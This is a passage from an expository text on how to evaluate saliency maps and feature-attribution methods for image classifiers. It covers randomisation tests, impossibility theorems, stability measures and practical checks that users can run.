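Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either. When Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16 and randomised the rest, a lake and a lawn remained unimportant. Randomising one convolution near the end of a ResNet-34 left the class scores correlated with the originals and the map largely unchanged, because residual connections carry activations around the randomised layer.

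Finally, they covered the regions each method marked as important with blurred patches and measured how quickly the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, the reverse of its ranking in the weight test. But most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a method that merely outlined that object would probably also do well on this test.

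Preserved layers cannot explain why guided backpropagation's maps hardly change when the entire network is random. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Nie and colleagues, who found that under certain conditions guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. The weight test is therefore a reasonable warning about a method on a particular task, but a poor way to rank methods. Researchers still use it; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps of a vision transformer.

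### When good advice has to jump

Some explanations are supposed to offer recourse, which means showing a person how to change a decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that this can conflict with stability. In one of their examples, a website rejects profile pictures with too little contrast. It squares the difference in average brightness between the background and the person, and accepts the picture if the result is large enough.

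The natural advice is to lighten the background if it is slightly lighter than the person, and to darken it if it is slightly darker. A barely visible change can therefore reverse the advice. If the explanation changed gradually from one to the other, the advice would at some point be to do nothing, and the website would still reject the picture.

To make this precise, let the score be *x*², where *x* is the brightness difference in arbitrary units. Suppose the user needs to raise the score by 1 and can change *x* by up to 2. Increasing *x* works whenever

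$$(x+2)^2 - x^2 = 4x + 4 \ge 1$$

which means *x* ≥ −0.75. By symmetry, decreasing *x* works whenever *x* ≤ 0.75. An explanation must therefore be positive above 0.75 and negative below −0.75. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, even though both directions would work there. SmoothGrad gives 2*x* for this function, however much noise it averages over, so it offers no help at *x* = 0.

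The theorem assumes that the explanation gives one direction per image and that the user can make only limited changes. It also assumes that the benefit to the user depends only on the model's output before and after the change, and that there is room to move along a straight line longer than the limit. Under these conditions, there is some continuous model for which no explanation can be both continuous and useful for recourse.

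This doesn't apply to models whose acceptable images form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable images is also acceptable. For those models, pointing to the nearest acceptable image satisfies both requirements. The contrast check is not convex, because averaging a picture with a light background and one with a dark background can remove the contrast altogether. Listing every direction that works is another solution, since the whole list can change gradually even when the best single direction changes abruptly.

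Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse should take priority when it conflicts with stability. Their theorem justifies an explanation that jumps from one remedy to another, but it doesn't show that the unstable maps in other experiments came from a choice between remedies.

### When an importance score is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) whether importance scores can be used to answer simple questions about a model, such as whether brightening a pixel would raise the class score. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its importance scores add up to the change in class score from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the class score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, each pixel's importance depends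 only on its own function.

An image with one pixel shows the problem. The baseline is black (*x* = 0) and the actual pixel is mid-grey (*x* = 0.5). The first model's score is 2*x*, which equals 1 at mid-grey. The second model's score rises from 0 to 2 at *x* = 0.25, then falls with a slope of −4, so it also equals 1 at mid-grey. Any method that satisfies completeness must therefore give the pixel an importance of 1 in both models. Yet brightening the pixel raises the first score and lowers the second. The plain gradient shows this difference, because it is 2 in the first model and −4 in the second.

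The theorem measures success by two rates. Specificity is the share of correct answers when one possibility is true, and sensitivity is the share when the alternative is true. For the least favourable pair of models, any rule that uses only the importances must satisfy

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already reaches the limit of 0.5 for each. The result requires a baseline outside the range of changes in question and a class of models that can vary freely outside that range, such as ordinary ReLU networks.

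This is a worst-case result, and training might avoid such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets and changed individual features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on the three image datasets.

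The image test covered single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own, so it is weaker evidence against using a map to find an important region. The theorem, however, also applies to groups of pixels.

A more reliable approach is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the score changes no faster than the feature, and the question is whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 can move the score by at least 0.01. Under the paper's formula, five random trials have a 92% chance of detecting such an effect. For ten pixels changing independently, about 20,000 trials are needed. This is impractical for thousands of pixels, so a practical test has to choose particular changes, such as blurring a whole region.

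### Judging a map by changes inside the network

If a classifier has changed its reasons, its explanation should change too. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore proposed dividing the change in the map by the change in the network. Their relative output stability is

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\big\lVert (M(x) - M(x')) / M(x) \big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

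where *x′* is a nearby image with the same predicted class, *M* is the map and *h* gives the class scores. The small number ε<sub>min</sub> prevents division by zero. A high value means the explanation is unstable. If the numerator is 0.6, a score change of 0.01 gives 60, while a score change of 3 gives 0.2.

A second version, relative representation stability, replaces the score change with the relative change in the network's internal activations. This matters when different units produce the same score. In the max(*x*, *y*) network, the ReLU's activation falls from 0.01 to zero while the score stays at 1, which explains why the map can change even though the score doesn't.

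These measures also have problems. Because they divide by each entry of the original map, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as a 900% change, even if neither value matters. The grey square still gets a perfect score. Agarwal and colleagues tested only tabular data on credit, bail and income, where SmoothGrad was the most stable method. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) still includes the measures in its survey of earlier work.

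Kiourti and colleagues instead changed which images count as similar. Two images must be close together, and their scores for the predicted class must differ by no more than a set amount. They then measured the average distance between the maps of similar images. For each photograph, they trained a generator to produce variants that met these conditions. Ordinary noise worked poorly because, in one example, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel value made the classifier mislabel about half of the copies.

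Kiourti and colleagues tested the new measure on well-trained networks and on versions whose training was stopped early. On CIFAR-10, these were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An older stability measure ranked integrated gradients last for the better network but fourth for the worse one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both, which they see as evidence that it measures the method rather than the network.

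The order may be consistent because the formula does not rescale the maps, so a method whose values are always small can look stable on any network. The definition of similar scores is also loose. The generated examples allowed a difference of 5, which would multiply the softmax odds by about 148 if the other scores stayed the same. Even identical scores for two images can be based on different evidence.

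### Checks a user can run

Repeating an explanation on about 20 slightly noisy copies of the image is an easy way to check whether it is unstable under ordinary sensor noise. It is best to blur the maps slightly before comparing them, so that reshuffling among neighbouring pixels doesn't look like a change of region, and to confirm that the class scores stayed about the same. This check will usually miss the rare change that an attacker would search for, and it can't show that a map is consistently wrong.

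Optimised masks, feature visualisations, SmoothGrad and LIME also depend on random numbers or on settings such as the number of steps. Running them again with different seeds, and then with twice as many steps, shows whether the result has settled. For integrated gradients, completeness specifies exactly what the entries should sum to, and a sum far from that value means that more steps are needed. Bilodeau and colleagues used 20 steps to approximate the integral, and Ghorbani and colleagues used 100. Agreement between runs does not rule out exploitation, since every search can find the same invisible pattern. Runs may also differ without either being wrong, because a photograph may contain two objects that each justify the label.

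A user can test whether a method uses what the classifier learned by randomising all the weights and comparing the maps from before and after, both signed and in absolute value. If the map barely changes, it may show little more than the image itself. A large change is weak evidence that the method uses what the classifier learned if the map is mostly noise. The test is fairer with an image of two objects, only one of which determines the label, than with a single object in the centre.

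Real photographs help to expose patterns that exist only because a search created them. For a feature visualisation, the user can check whether photographs containing the pattern activate the same unit and similar photographs without it do not. For a counterfactual, the user can look for unedited photographs with the suggested feature, as Augustin and colleagues did with spoons on wooden tables. These checks can't fully separate a cause from whatever usually accompanies it, and suitable photographs may not exist.

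The most direct way to check a saliency map is to change the marked region and see whether the classifier's score changes. Changing an unmarked region of the same size provides a comparison. Repeating the test with blur, flat grey and a patch from another photograph helps because any one filling can affect the score by itself. A much larger drop for the marked region is good evidence that the classifier depends on something there, but it does not show which pattern matters, and that pattern could be one that nobody can see. If the score hardly changes, the region may be irrelevant, or the rest of the image may contain enough evidence for the same label. Hiding everything except the marked region helps to tell these cases apart, though the classifier may respond unpredictably to such an unusual image.
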